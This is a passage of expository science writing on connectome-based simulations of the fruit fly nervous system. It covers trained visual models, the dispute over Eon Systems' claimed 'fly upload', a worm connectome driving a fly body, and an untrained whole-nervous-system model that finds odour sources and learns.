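The largest reduction comes from the regularity of the eye, which anatomists knew about before anyone had a connectome. The last two steps come from the connectome and cut the number about five-hundredfold.

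The training task was to estimate optic flow, the direction and speed of apparent movement at each point in an image. The group took 23 scenes from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film, converted them to greyscale, and fed them to the simulated photoreceptors. A second, smaller network called a decoder turned the activity of 34 cell types into an estimate of the flow. The decoder received the activity at only one instant, so the fly network had to compare the present image with earlier ones.

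After each batch of clips, the program calculated how a small change in each parameter would alter the error, then moved each one slightly in the direction that reduced it. This procedure, called gradient descent, ran for about 250,000 rounds and used no recordings of neural activity. The decoder learned at the same time. Judging by its dimensions, it had roughly 7,400 weights, ten times the number of free parameters in the fly network, but the group compared only the fly network with real neurons.

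### How well the predictions matched

The group compared the trained network with measurements from 26 earlier studies. For 32 cell types, experiments had established whether the cell responds more strongly when light increases or when it decreases. The median prediction across the trained copies was right for all 32, and the copy with the lowest task error was right for 30.

The trained networks also correctly predicted that the fly's T4 and T5 cells would be selective for the direction of motion and that the cells that send them input would not be. T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones. Each type has four subtypes, one each for motion up, down, left and right.

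The model also shows how a T4 cell can respond more strongly to upward motion than to downward motion. The cell receives fast excitation from the centre of its field of view and slower inhibition from a point slightly higher up. A bright edge moving upwards crosses the centre first, so the cell responds before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving downwards crosses the higher point first, so the delayed inhibition arrives together with the excitation and cancels much of it. Electrical recordings from living flies had already supported this explanation. The model also predicts that T4 cells with the same preferred direction excite one another, an interaction biologists had paid little attention to.

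Other predictions are new and could be wrong. In the model, a cell type called TmY3 appears to be selective for motion although it receives no input from other cells known to detect motion, so it may belong to a separate pathway. The model also makes mistakes. In its best-performing copies, Tm4, which sends input to the T5 cells, responded incorrectly to a brief flash at a single point.

### Fifty copies and three answers

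Because many settings might fit the same wiring and task, Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model. The copies reached similar errors with a variety of parameter values. They fell into three groups based on their predictions for the T4 subtype that prefers upward motion in real flies. In one group the cell correctly preferred upward motion (average error on the film clips 5.297), in another it preferred downward motion (5.316), and in the third it had no preference (5.357).

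The cell preferred the wrong direction in the second group, yet those copies estimated optic flow with an error only 0.4% higher than the correct ones. Across all 50 copies, those with lower task error tended to have more accurate selectivity in T4, T5 and their inputs, but the correlation was 0.60, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. A researcher who trained only one copy could easily have ended up with a model that performed well on the task but was wrong about the circuit.

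The group traced the reversal to two other cell types, Mi4 and Mi9, which inhibit T4 from opposite sides. In real flies, Mi4 responds to light and Mi9 to darkness. In the reversed copies, these roles were swapped, so the inhibition triggered by a bright edge came from the wrong side. Recording only the T4 cells that prefer upward motion, and discarding the copies that disagreed, would also have given the right answer for Mi4 and Mi9. This illustrates the theorists' result that a few recordings can determine properties that the wiring doesn't specify.

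### What the wiring contributed and what the training contributed

Lappalainen and colleagues also built versions of the model with some of the constraints removed, which helps show what each constraint contributes. They first kept the full connectome but gave the neurons and synapses random properties, training only the decoder. These networks still predicted correctly which cells prefer light and which prefer darkness, but they predicted poorly which cells detect motion and in which direction. The preference for light or darkness therefore follows largely from the wiring and the signs of the connections, so the score of 32 out of 32 is weaker evidence for training than it first appears.

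They then trained networks with less of the wiring specified. Networks given only which cell types connect had to learn which individual cells connect and how strongly, and they predicted neural activity poorly. Networks given which cells connect, but not by how many synapses, could identify the direction-selective cells but not their preferred directions. Predictions of the preference for light or darkness stayed accurate as long as the networks had the measured signs of the connections. Merging the four T4 subtypes into one, and likewise the T5 subtypes, did not worsen the predictions, but merging all the cell types into one excitatory, one inhibitory and one mixed class made them as bad as those of the random networks.

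The group suspected that the method works because each neuron connects to only a few others, which leaves fewer ways to do the task. To test this, they trained artificial networks to read handwritten digits and used them as stand-ins for brains. They copied each network's connections and their signs into a new network with random strengths, then trained it on the same digits. The activity of corresponding neurons in the two networks had a median correlation of 0.85 when each network had 10% of the possible connections, and 0.38 when each had 80%. When the new network also received rough measurements of the strengths, each up to 50% too high or too low, the correlation stayed above 0.9 at every density.

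This result is encouraging, but the test was easier than the problem neuroscientists face. Signals in these networks travelled in one direction, without the loops that make activity hard to infer. The copy was also trained on exactly the task the original had learned, whereas the designers of a brain model have to guess what a circuit evolved to do.

### Heading and walking

The fly's sense of heading is a harder case because the circuit has to hold a value over time. Its neurons form a ring, and the position of an active patch on the ring represents the direction the fly faces. The patch has to move when the fly turns and stay put when it doesn't. In the one-neuron example, activity lasts only when $\alpha N$ is close to 1, so a circuit of this kind might be very sensitive to synapse strengths that a connectome does not give. Duan, Dong and Fiete (2025) built a model of the circuit using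 wiring from the connectome. The circuit's sensitivity may depend on its design, though. According to Minnick and colleagues, an earlier spiking model, built from the known cell types of one of the structures involved, reproduced the heading signal over a wide range of parameters.

The heading signal matters for cognition because it is stored information that the fly can use when it can no longer tell from the scene which way it is facing. A model that kept an accurate heading through a series of turns, and lost it when its connections were shuffled, would come closer to the working definition of cognition than any model of feeding.

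Walking depends on a rhythm rather than a stored value. Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025) simulated the wiring of the nerve cord, which controls the legs, and identified a small circuit that generates the walking rhythm. As with the lobster circuits, a model can produce the right rhythm with the wrong parameters, but biologists can still use it to choose which cells to silence. Brunton and colleagues include the heading and walking models among those that use further biological observations to make up for unmeasured properties, and they credit this approach with predicting some important features of neural activity, including motor rhythms.

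### Fitting models to recordings

A modeller can also train a network to reproduce recorded activity instead of to perform a task. Ito, Haufler and colleagues did this in *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* (2026), using a model of about 67,000 neurons in mouse primary visual cortex. The model draws on electron-microscope maps, measurements of synapses and single cells, and recordings from many types of neuron. Training took about 6.5 hours on one graphics processor, because the simulator can calculate how each parameter affects the error.

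The group trained the model only on brief responses to drifting gratings (moving stripes). The model then reproduced known properties of the different cell types and also worked on new contrasts and natural scenes. This is a better test than the Fudan group's fit to resting brain scans. But training also changed the connections, particularly the inhibitory ones, which it sorted into distinct groups with an unusually large influence on the network. Only new measurements in mice can show whether real cortex has such groups or whether they are merely a convenient solution that the training algorithm found.

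Models at the other extreme have no measured wiring. Wang and colleagues' 2025 foundation model of mouse visual cortex, for example, is an artificial network that learns to predict the activity of neurons from what the mouse is watching. Such a model can be useful without resembling the tissue, because it can give a good description of what each neuron responds to. In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, scientists used a network of this kind to compare how similarly pairs of neurons respond, then checked an electron-microscope map to see which pairs connect. Neurons with similar responses tended to connect to each other, across the layers of the cortex and across visual areas.

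A model that fits recordings well may still be wrong about what happens when someone interferes with the brain. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* tested this by fitting a standard network and a biologically constrained one to recordings, then comparing their predictions with experiments in which light switched cells on or off. The constrained networks generalised better to these conditions, and the journal *eLife* called the evidence "compelling". Zanichelli and colleagues write that recordings of undisturbed activity are often not enough to fix a model's parameters, and that researchers need data from targeted interventions. They add that data on both the wiring and the activity of the same animal are exceptionally rare.

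### How much credit the structure deserves

Shiu and colleagues fitted only one number, so most of what their model predicted had to come from the wiring. When an algorithm fits hundreds of numbers to a goal, the predictions could come from the fitting instead, so the modeller needs to compare the model with networks that are wired differently. In the visual study, comparisons with random and partly constrained networks show that measured wiring helps to predict what individual fly neurons do. They don't show that a network needs this wiring to detect motion, since an ordinary artificial network can also learn optic flow. Lappalainen and colleagues trained one with 414,666 parameters to estimate the lowest error their own model could be expected to reach.

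A stricter test of the wiring would train another 50 copies with shuffled connections, each with its own new decoder. These controls would have the same number of free parameters as the original network, whereas the versions with partial wiring give the algorithm more freedom.

Choosing a task also requires some of the understanding that copying was supposed to make unnecessary, since the group had to know that this part of the brain detects motion. But they assumed much less than Spaun's designers, who specified a function for each area. Lappalainen and colleagues specified one goal for the whole circuit and left the rest to the wiring and the training algorithm, so they could discover how the cells share the work. If nobody knows a circuit's purpose, however, there is no obvious task to train on. Fitting the model to recordings avoids this problem, but only where recordings exist.

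The visual model performs quite well, since the trained networks beat both the decoder alone and networks with random parameters, though the group did not compare their accuracy with a living fly's. It also handles some new inputs, responding correctly to flashes and moving edges after training only on film clips. Its parameters stay fixed after training, so it cannot learn as it runs, and detecting motion from the last fraction of a second of input is not cognition under the working definition. Lappalainen and colleagues did not test how damage affects the model, but doing so could check their explanation of T4. If the cell's preference for one direction comes mainly from the timing of inhibition from Mi4, silencing Mi4 should weaken that preference in both the model and a living fly.

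## Connecting a brain model to a simulated body

None of the fly brain models described so far moves a body. Shiu and colleagues' network ends at a motor neuron, and Lappalainen and colleagues' visual network ends at a decoder that estimates motion. In a living fly, every movement changes what the animal senses next. To reproduce this closed loop, a modeller needs a simulated body and an interface between that body and the brain model. The interface can determine so much of the simulated fly's behaviour that lifelike movement may reveal little about the brain model. Two models from 2026 illustrate this problem. One is a virtual fly that its makers called an upload, and the other is a fly body that walked under the control of a worm's connectome.

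### Bodies that can already walk

Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, built a simulated body from microscope images of a female fly, which they had taken apart and chemically stripped of soft tissue. The body has 67 rigid parts linked at 66 joints, which allow 102 independent movements. The physics engine MuJoCo calculates how the parts move under gravity, contact with the ground and the forces at each joint. Motors at the joints take the place of muscles. The group warns against treating the motors' control signals as biologically meaningful, although the resulting forces are a better approximation of what muscles do.

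The body also needs a controller. Vaxenburg and colleagues used imitation learning, training an artificial neural network to copy the movements of walking flies from about 64 minutes of video. At each simulation step, the network received more reward the closer the simulated body and legs were to the positions of the real ones, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights to increase the reward. Training took about a billion steps. The trained network computes leg movements from the body's sensors and a steering command of six numbers that specify the desired change in the body's position and orientation.

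In a real fly, the ventral nerve cord, the counterpart of our spinal cord, turns the brain's commands into leg movements. The group did not intend their network as an exact model of the nerve cord. Their simulated fly can walk along a chosen path without a brain model.

Eon Systems used a different body, NeuroMechFly, from a laboratory at EPFL in Lausanne. *NeuroMechFly v2, simulating embodied sensorimotor control in adult Drosophila* (Wang-Chen, Stimpfling and colleagues, 2024) added vision, smell, feedback from the body's own movements, and sticky feet for rough ground. The researchers also linked the body to a visual network constrained by the connectome, which EPFL says let them model how a fly might chase another during courtship. According to Vaxenburg and colleagues, NeuroMechFly combines a hand-designed walking controller with a trained steering controller.

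### What the interface can hide

Let $b_t$ be the state of the body and its surroundings at step $t$, and $x_t$ the state of the simulated neurons. A closed loop then has three parts:

$$I_t = E(b_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = f(I_t, x_t), \qquad b_{t+1} = P(b_t,\, D(x_{t+1}))$$

$E$ turns sensations into input for the neurons, $f$ is the brain model, $D$ turns the neurons' activity into forces on the body, and $P$ is the physics engine. $E$ and $D$ make up the interface.

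Viewers see $b$ but not $f$, the only part that contains the copied wiring. If $D$ includes a controller that can already walk, the brain model only has to signal when to go and which way to turn. If $D$ is a large network trained to produce realistic walking, it may learn to do this from almost any activity that varies with leg movement. In either case, a realistic walk is weak evidence that $f$ resembles a fly's brain.

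### Inside Eon's virtual fly

A video from Eon Systems shows a simulated fly walking through a sandpit towards slices of banana. When virtual dust gathers on its body, it stops to clean itself, then walks on and eats. Eon describes the system as an integration of existing models. Shiu and colleagues' spiking network serves as the brain, Lappalainen and colleagues' network handles vision, and NeuroMechFly is the body.

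The brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. The program activates sensory neurons that match what is happening to the body, calculates the brain's response, moves the body for 15 milliseconds, and starts again. Eon accepts that this may be too slow for some behaviours. A fly beats its wings about 200 times per second, so about three wingbeats would pass between exchanges.

Taste neurons respond to invisible cues that lead the fly to the food, and touch neurons in the antennae respond to the dust. For output, the program reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. oDN1 neurons set the forward speed, DNa01 and DNa02 control turning, and a group of antennal descending neurons starts grooming. Feeding depends on the motor neuron MN9. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, many of which work in groups, and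 Eon acknowledges that its selection is sparse.

Pre-trained controllers turn these signals into movement. Eon compares the descending neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let an observer predict where the car will go without simulating the engine. This is a fair defence of a model that predicts a fly's decisions, but a car still needs an engine to move. In the virtual fly, the controllers replace a nerve cord with about 15,000 neurons. Eon says the controllers had learned to imitate a fly's walk, so the leg movements in the video are not evidence that the copied brain can produce them.

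Eon also set the strength of the connections between brain and body by hand. It chose how fast a taste makes the sensory neurons fire and how much a given firing rate in DNa02 turns the body. Eon says it made such choices "somewhat arbitrarily". They are free parameters, and it does not give their values in its account.

The program passes the visual network's activity to the matching neurons in the spiking model, but Eon calls this input "decorative" because it barely affects what the fly does. Shapes looming towards the fly activate escape neurons in the brain model, but the company has not yet given the body an escape response.

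The copied wiring therefore determines how signals from the sensory neurons affect a handful of command neurons. This is a real contribution, since nobody wrote a rule that sugar should activate MN9. But according to the essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, the video cannot show this, because a short script that made the fly groom when dusty, eat when it touched sugar, and otherwise walk forward would produce much the same video. The essay adds that a video published with NeuroMechFly v2 shows similar behaviour produced without a connectome.

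### The dispute over the word "upload"

Andregg, Eon's chief executive, called the result "a real uploaded animal". He also acknowledged that the fly could not form long-term memories, and that the company could not trace the motor neurons because nobody had scanned the body. His co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross went further, calling the fly "a copy of a biological brain" and denying that it was an animation or a reinforcement learning policy mimicking biology. Clark (2026) copied his statement to an online discussion group in *The First whole-brain emulation*.

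Wissner-Gross was right in a narrow sense that the movement is not an animation, since a physics engine calculates it as it happens. His denial that it comes from a trained policy is misleading, because although the spiking brain model is not one, the controllers that move the legs were trained to mimic a fly.

The founders also gave different accuracy figures. Andregg claimed 91%, while Wissner-Gross wrote, in a post partly reprinted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, that the 2024 brain model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. The 95% figure may come from Shiu and colleagues' test of which cell types raise part of the proboscis, in which the model was right about 101 of 106. Neither figure measures how the fly in the video behaves.

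Eon was far more careful in its technical account, saying that the results did not prove that structure alone could produce a fly's full range of behaviour, and that a broader range would probably require learning, more detailed motor interfaces and more functional data. When The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* appeared, the company had released code for the brain model, which was based on Shiu and colleagues' 2024 paper, but not for the new part, the connection between brain and body.

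Besides objecting to the built-in walking, the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, said that the video used two different models. The lights that flicker beside the fly come from the visual network, while the spiking model triggers the behaviour. Eon has said that vision is decorative, so the brain activity on display had almost nothing to do with what the fly was doing.

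Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who has long advocated preserving brains for future uploading, called the video misleading in a statement on X. He thinks the main thing the field lacks is a catalogue of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves electrically and chemically, which will take years, possibly decades, to complete. He would accept the claim only when more than 100,000 simulated neurons behave as they would in a real fly doing the same thing. He also accused Eon of trying to take credit for a future success of the whole field in order to raise money.

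*No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), in The Verge, includes further objections. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard Medical School, wanted comparisons with real flies on defined measures. Shahab Bakhtiari of the University of Montreal wanted enough detail for others to reproduce the work. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said that the company was "not even close" to capturing the whole brain, because its model lacked details such as transmitters and connection strengths. This is partly unfair, since the model uses predicted transmitters, but it estimates every connection's strength from a count of synapses. The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejected the phrase "uploaded animal" because even a perfect emulation of the brain would leave out the rest of the animal.

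Andregg stood by the claim, telling The Verge that he did not regard uploading as all-or-nothing and that he and his collaborators thought the fly was "conscious in a limited sense". The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* replies that if a partial upload counts, Shiu and colleagues had already made one in 2024, and so has anyone who ever put anatomical wiring into a model. This is a good argument for keeping the word "upload" for something stronger. The stricter definition of emulation requires the same internal causes as in the animal. Eon's system does not meet it at least from the descending neurons onwards, where trained controllers do the work of the fly's neurons.

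Philip Shiu, who built the brain model and now works at Eon, conceded much of this. He said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that it was fair to say the fly was not a "full blown copy", and that he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model". The essay's suggested wording, a first integration of connectome-based brain and body models into a closed loop, would probably have caused no dispute.

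### A worm's connectome in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton and colleagues posted a preprint about a model they called the digital sphinx. They had begun the project the previous December. According to The Transmitter, Brunton had reviewed several grant applications that proposed similar models. She also knew of Eon's work, since the company had approached her and her colleague John Tuthill about a collaboration that never happened. The digital sphinx puts the 302-neuron connectome of the worm *C. elegans* into the fly body that Vaxenburg and colleagues built.

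Brunton and colleagues set the strength and sign of the worm's connections from synapse counts and transmitters, much as Shiu and colleagues had done for the fly. The neurons had graded activity instead of spikes, as most neurons in the worm do. The interface, however, was deliberately absurd:

1. The fly body's 148 sensors report the angles of its legs and body and how fast these are changing.
2. A fixed set of random weights mixes these readings and passes them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether a neuron normally detects touch or chemicals.
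3. The activity spreads through the worm's connectome to its motor neurons.
4. An artificial neural network, the decoder, squeezes the motor neurons' activity through a bottleneck of 16 numbers and turns it into commands for the 42 motors in the fly's six legs.

Reinforcement learning trained only the decoder, which was rewarded when the legs followed the recorded movements of real walking flies. The worm's synapses and neurons did not change.

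The sphinx, a simulated fly body controlled by a model of a worm's brain, walked realistically, with plausible joint angles and coordination between the legs. It did so even though worms have no legs and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues concluded that they had learned nothing about either animal from the model.

They think the worm's connectome served as a reservoir, a fixed network that turns its input into many different signals for a trained readout to use. If so, a randomly connected network might work as well. This is plausible because Vaxenburg and colleagues' controller learned to walk using signals from the body and a steering command. The sphinx's decoder also receives signals from the body, but only after they have passed through the worm's neurons, which may have done little beyond carrying information about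 the legs.

The comparison with Eon's fly is imperfect. The Transmitter reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join its components, while the company says that it chose the mappings by hand and that training produced the walking controllers. If the company is right, no decoder learned to translate its brain model's activity, and the spiking network had to activate particular neurons with known roles. The sphinx had no such requirement, so it shows how misleading a trained interface can be but does not prove that Eon's fly works the same way. Srinivas Turaga, a senior author of the visual network, told The Transmitter that any random network might produce a walking fly if connected to NeuroMechFly the way Eon connected its model. He said that without published details nobody could tell whether Eon's model was more accurate than a random network.

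### What the reviewers wanted to know

*eLife* published an unrevised version of the study with three reviews on 17 August 2026. In its assessment, the journal called the work "valuable" and the evidence for its main point "solid", but asked for more extensive analysis and a better description of the methods.

The most important gap is that Brunton and colleagues did not try a random network as a control, though they state that one would have done as well. The first reviewer suggested replacing the worm's connectome with a random network, a shuffled version of itself, or some other simple system. Without such a control, the sphinx shows that an irrelevant connectome can be sufficient for realistic walking, but not that the connectome is unnecessary.

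The worm's wiring may be relevant. A worm crawls by bending its body in a regular wave, and the second reviewer suspected that the decoder was exploiting real rhythms in the worm's circuits. The third reviewer similarly argued that fly walking probably depends on simple rhythm-generating circuits, so a decoder that turned the worm's rhythm into the movement of six legs might be doing something worth studying. Brunton and colleagues attribute the cycles in the worm's neural activity to the simulated legs, whose stepping drives the sensory neurons. Holding the sensory input constant would help settle this, because if the worm's neurons kept oscillating, they would have a rhythm of their own to contribute.

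The third reviewer also expected the method to be harder to apply to behaviours that are not rhythmic, such as navigating by sight. That seems likely, because such a task requires the network to store information that the current position of the legs doesn't provide.

The same reviewer asked the hardest question, which was whether Brunton and colleagues could have told from the results if their model meant anything, had they used a fly's connectome and connected the senses correctly. They knew that their actual model was meaningless because they had built it from the wrong animal. The second reviewer wondered whether a meaningful solution would use only a few neurons, unlike the sphinx's.

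Shuffling the model's connections partly tests whether the wiring matters, and the test doesn't require knowing beforehand that the connectome is wrong. If the body walks equally well with shuffled connections and a newly trained decoder, the walking is not evidence that the wiring is accurate. But even an accurate fly connectome might do no better than a shuffled one, because a powerful enough decoder can make up for bad wiring. The modeller would then have to restrict the decoder, for example by letting each motor neuron drive only the muscle it serves in the animal. Brunton and colleagues recommend accurate connections of this kind, although biologists have not yet identified all of the fly's sensory and motor neurons.

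The first reviewer thought the warning should cover any heavily trained model, including academic ones. Their builders sometimes justify reinforcement learning as a stand-in for the learning and tuning that happen as an animal develops. That may be reasonable when the model predicts something outside its training, but the sphinx had no such result.

### Both models under the four tests

Brunton and colleagues evaluated the sphinx more thoroughly than Eon evaluated its fly. They compared the sphinx's joint movements with those of real flies, though they show examples and a video without giving an overall error. Eon's video shows a simulated fly reaching food, but the company does not report how often it succeeds or how long a living fly would take.

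Neither group tested shuffled connections. In Eon's fly, shuffling would probably impair feeding, since Shiu and colleagues' network rarely activated MN9 after they shuffled its weights. The legs would still walk properly whenever oDN1 happened to fire, because the gait does not come from the connectome.

Neither demonstration tested its model much in new situations. The sphinx performed the movement it was trained to imitate. Eon's fly had a simple arena and a short sequence of events, and neither model's simulated neurons can learn. A harder trial for Eon's fly would offer food and dust at the same moment, or sugar mixed with something bitter, so that the brain model had to resolve conflicting signals. When the fly in the video interrupts its search to groom, its brain needs no stored information, despite the appearance of memory. The dust is in the simulated world, and the fly responds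 when there is enough of it.

Neither group reports damaging its model to see how behavior changes. Silencing DNa02 in Eon's model would impair turning, but only because the company made that neuron control turning. A useful experiment would silence cells further upstream that the designers gave no role, and compare the result with living flies. The sphinx can't be tested this way because no living animal has a worm's neurons and a fly's legs.

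Neither model has shown cognition by the working definition. Eon's fly probably does contain copied reflexes from the spiking model, and the closed loop would let scientists test how they combine, though Eon's video was a poor test of this.

### Adding the nerve cord

Newer connectomes could remove part of the problem. One from a male fly includes the nerve cord, so a modeller can simulate the neurons between the brain's commands and the muscles instead of training a controller to replace them. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, calls this a potential game changer for simulations.

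After its release, people posted videos of the connectome apparently playing the shooting game Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber fly said it could play only the one track it had learned. Some projects trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, as in the sphinx, while others trained the connectome's own weights. Mineault wrote that getting a complete loop to work in an intact connectome is still a research problem.

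## An untrained fly nervous system that finds odour sources and learns

In an October 2026 preprint, Minnick and colleagues described a complete loop of the kind Mineault had in mind. They connected a simulation of one female fly's brain and nerve cord to a simulated body, without fitting any parameters. The model reached an average of 30.25 of 32 odour sources, compared with 5.80 for a rewired control and 2.20 for a random walk. It also learned to avoid an odour it had previously approached. No other fly model has come as close to navigating and learning without training. However, a hand-written steering rule closes the loop, and most of the navigation depends on it.

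### Two rules between the network and the body

The wiring comes from BANC, a connectome that covers the brain and nerve cord of the same animal, so a signal can travel from a sensory neuron to the motor neurons of the legs. The network has 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses, though about 6,400 of the cells counted as neurons are glia or other cells, which rarely fire. Each neuron follows the equations of Shiu and colleagues and uses the same constants. The network is untrained, but one of those constants, the weight per synapse, was fitted.

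The interface consists of two fixed rules that run every 50 milliseconds. The input rule converts the odour at each side of the head into firing rates for the smell receptors, and dark shapes in view into firing rates for the visual neurons that detect approaching objects. The output rule sets the size of each leg's steps from the activity of that leg's motor neurons. NeuroMechFly's built-in walking controller produces the stepping movements.

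The output rule steers the fly by shortening the steps on one side of its body. The amount of shortening for an odour depends on a number that the group calls the valence. To calculate it, the program counts the spikes of 104 output neurons of the mushroom body, the structure that flies need for learning about smells. It subtracts the spikes of neurons that drive avoidance from those of neurons that drive approach, then divides by a fixed number. A positive valence turns the fly towards the odour and a negative one turns it away.

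### Fifteen known pathways

Before using the body, Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways with known roles in living flies. For each one, they stimulated the first group of neurons and recorded from the target. A pathway passed if the target responded, the response fell by more than half in a rewired network, and the pathway met a criterion based on the animal's behaviour. They wrote down all the criteria in advance.

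| Outcome | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Passed (7) | Sugar activates the feeding neuron MN9; bitter taste suppresses it; two sets of looming detectors activate the giant fibre, which triggers escape; the steering neurons DNa02 and PFL3 raise leg activity on one side; DNg12, a grooming command, activates the front legs |
| Passed in part (4) | Giant fibre to the jump muscle; the steering neuron DNa01; DNp09, which makes flies walk or freeze; MDN, which makes them walk backwards |
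| Failed (4) | Sugar on the legs; the looming detector LC4 alone at the standard stimulus; two visual pathways for retreat and courtship |

The bitter result is the most convincing. Strong bitter input cut MN9's response to sugar from 1.9 spikes per second to 0.02, although the group had predicted that the model would fail this test because the last connections from the bitter pathway to MN9 are mostly excitatory. Shuffling only the outgoing connections of the bitter-sensing neurons removed most of the suppression.

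The passes for DNa02 and PFL3 are less convincing. In a living fly, the DNa02 neuron on one side of the body turns the animal towards that side. In the model, stimulating it raised the activity of the leg motor neurons on that side, which met the criterion. But in the simulated body, more activity means longer steps, so the fly would turn towards the opposite side.

### Why a pathway needs about 2% of its target's input

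Pathways generally drove their targets if they supplied at least about 2% of the target's input synapses. One type of looming detector, LPLC2, supplies 6.5% of the giant fibre's input and made it fire about 45 times per second. LC4, which supplies 2.2%, had no effect when it fired 40 times per second but drove the giant fibre when it fired 80 or more times per second. Seven pathways that supplied 0.03% or less never drove their targets. If the pattern held in living flies, researchers could use a connectome to predict which pathways can drive their targets.

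The percentage probably stands in for the number of synapses. A model neuron fires when enough synapses deliver input at once, whatever share of the total they make up, and in a silent network the other synapses contribute nothing. The two MN9 cells have 4,608 input synapses between them, so 2% is about 46 per cell. That is close to the number that can hold one of these neurons at its threshold, which is about 51 if the sending cells fire 100 times per second. A target with ten times as many inputs should respond to a much smaller share of them. Minnick and colleagues accept that the boundary depends on the model's synaptic weight and threshold.

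The partial passes reflect information missing from the connectome, such as electrical connections. In a fly, the main link from the giant fibre to the motor neurons for the jump muscle is electrical, and its 13 chemical synapses onto them make up only 0.5% of their input. When synapses were added by hand to replace the electrical link, the signal began to get through at 104 synapses on each side, and at 208 the motor neuron fired once for every giant fibre spike. Adding 52 synapses, about 4% of the input, was apparently too weak, so 2% is not a reliable threshold for an effective connection even in this model.

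DNa02 turns a walking fly by shortening the steps on its own side, but a silent network has no leg activity to reduce. When the group gave every neuron a random background input of two spikes per second, DNa02 did lower the leg activity on its own side, though the effect narrowly missed the threshold for a pass. The same background weakened MN9's response to sugar enough that it no longer passed. The group suggests matching the background to the activity measured in walking flies instead of using a uniform one.

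### Finding odour sources

In the main experiment, the group ran 20 simulated flies through nine arenas, which had up to four walls each and 32 odour sources in total. The flies had the same wiring but different random input. Each had 20 seconds per arena, and a source counted as found when the fly came within 2.5 millimetres of it. The worst intact fly found 27 sources and the best rewired one found 11. A program that was given the location of every source and walked straight at the nearest found 29 if walls stopped it and all 32 if it could slide along them.

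Minnick and colleagues then removed the mushroom body by cutting every connection to and from its 4,608 cells. These flies found only 3.45 sources, although they walked about a third faster than intact ones. In a smaller arena with three sources, flies without a mushroom body found none in 20 runs, while flies that had lost 4,608 randomly chosen neurons found 2.55 on average.

To test whether the model needed its senses, the group recorded the leg commands from each run and replayed them, ignoring the network's output, in a body that started facing 30 degrees to one side. The replays reached 2% of the sources, while the model with working senses reached 94% from the same rotated start. The model was clearly responding to the odour as it moved, but replaying the commands of any controller that steers by feedback would also fail, whether or not it contains a connectome.

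### Learning to avoid an odour

About 4,500 neurons called Kenyon cells carry information about odours through the mushroom body to its output neurons. When a fly smells something and is then punished, dopamine weakens the synapses from the active Kenyon cells to certain output neurons. The fly then approaches the odour less and avoids it more.

The group added a rule of this kind to 8,377 of the 15,523 connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons. While a reinforcement signal standing in for dopamine was on, a connection weakened if its Kenyon cell had fired recently and its output neuron was firing. Over six training episodes of six seconds each, the average weight of these connections fell from 0.513 to 0.138 millivolts, and the valence fell from 1.41 to −0.33. All 20 flies reached the odour source before training and none did afterwards. The trained flies typically came no closer than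 19.6 millimetres.

A control showed that the flies had not learned anything about the odour. When the group gave the reinforcement signal without any odour, the valence fell to −0.29, and again none of the 20 flies reached the source. The connections weakened anyway because two-thirds of the Kenyon cells were firing with no odour present. In a living fly, only 5 to 10% respond to an odour.

The excess activity comes from an earlier stage of the smell pathway, where two groups of neurons excite each other in a loop. In living flies, much of this excitation passes through electrical synapses, and inhibition is stronger overall. The model treats every chemical synapse in the loop as full-strength excitation, so a little input can start activity that never stops. The researchers reduced the output of one class of 105 neurons in the loop to 15% of its original strength. About 6% of the Kenyon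 cells then responded to an odour, and few fired without one.

| Training | Valence after training | Flies that reached the source |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, odour and reinforcement | −0.33 | 0 of 20 |
| Original network, reinforcement only | −0.29 | 0 of 20 |
| Scaled network, odour and reinforcement | −0.53 | 0 of 20 |
| Scaled network, reinforcement only | 1.38 | 20 of 20 |

With this change, the learning depended on the odour. The claim that nothing was fitted is not quite true of this result, because Minnick and colleagues chose the 15% to bring the Kenyon cells into a realistic range. However, they set the rule for choosing it before trying any values, and adjusting one number to get associative learning is a minor compromise.

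The flies did not learn to tell one odour from another, because the arena's single odour activates every smell receptor. In separate tests without the body, training the scaled network on one odour also weakened its response to others, more so for odours that activated more of the same receptor types. Living flies generalise in a similar way.

### What the connectome contributes to steering

The steering rule limits what these experiments can show. Let $L$ and $R$ be the strength of the odour on the left and right of the head, $M$ their mean, and $v$ the valence. For a positive valence, the program multiplies the step size on the side with the stronger odour by

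$$m = 1 - 0.8\,v\,e, \qquad e = \tanh\!\left[\left(500\,\frac{L-R}{M}\right)^{2}\right]$$

and never lets $m$ go below 0.3. Suppose the odour is 0.4% stronger on the left. The expression in round brackets is 2, so $e$ is almost exactly 1. With the intact network's valence of 1.41, $m$ reaches its minimum, and the left legs take steps at 30% of their normal size. The fly turns sharply left. With the rewired network's valence of 0.11, the steps shrink by only 9% and the fly barely turns. Without a mushroom body the valence is zero, so the rule cannot turn the fly towards an odour whatever the rest of the network does.

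The rule takes $L$ and $R$ directly from the arena, not from the neurons. The same 0.4% difference makes the receptors on the two sides fire about 120.3 and 119.7 times per second, and nobody has shown that the network can use so small a contrast. The connectome contributes only one number to odour steering, the valence, which contains no information about direction. The connectome also sets the size of each leg's steps and can influence which way the fly turns at a wall.

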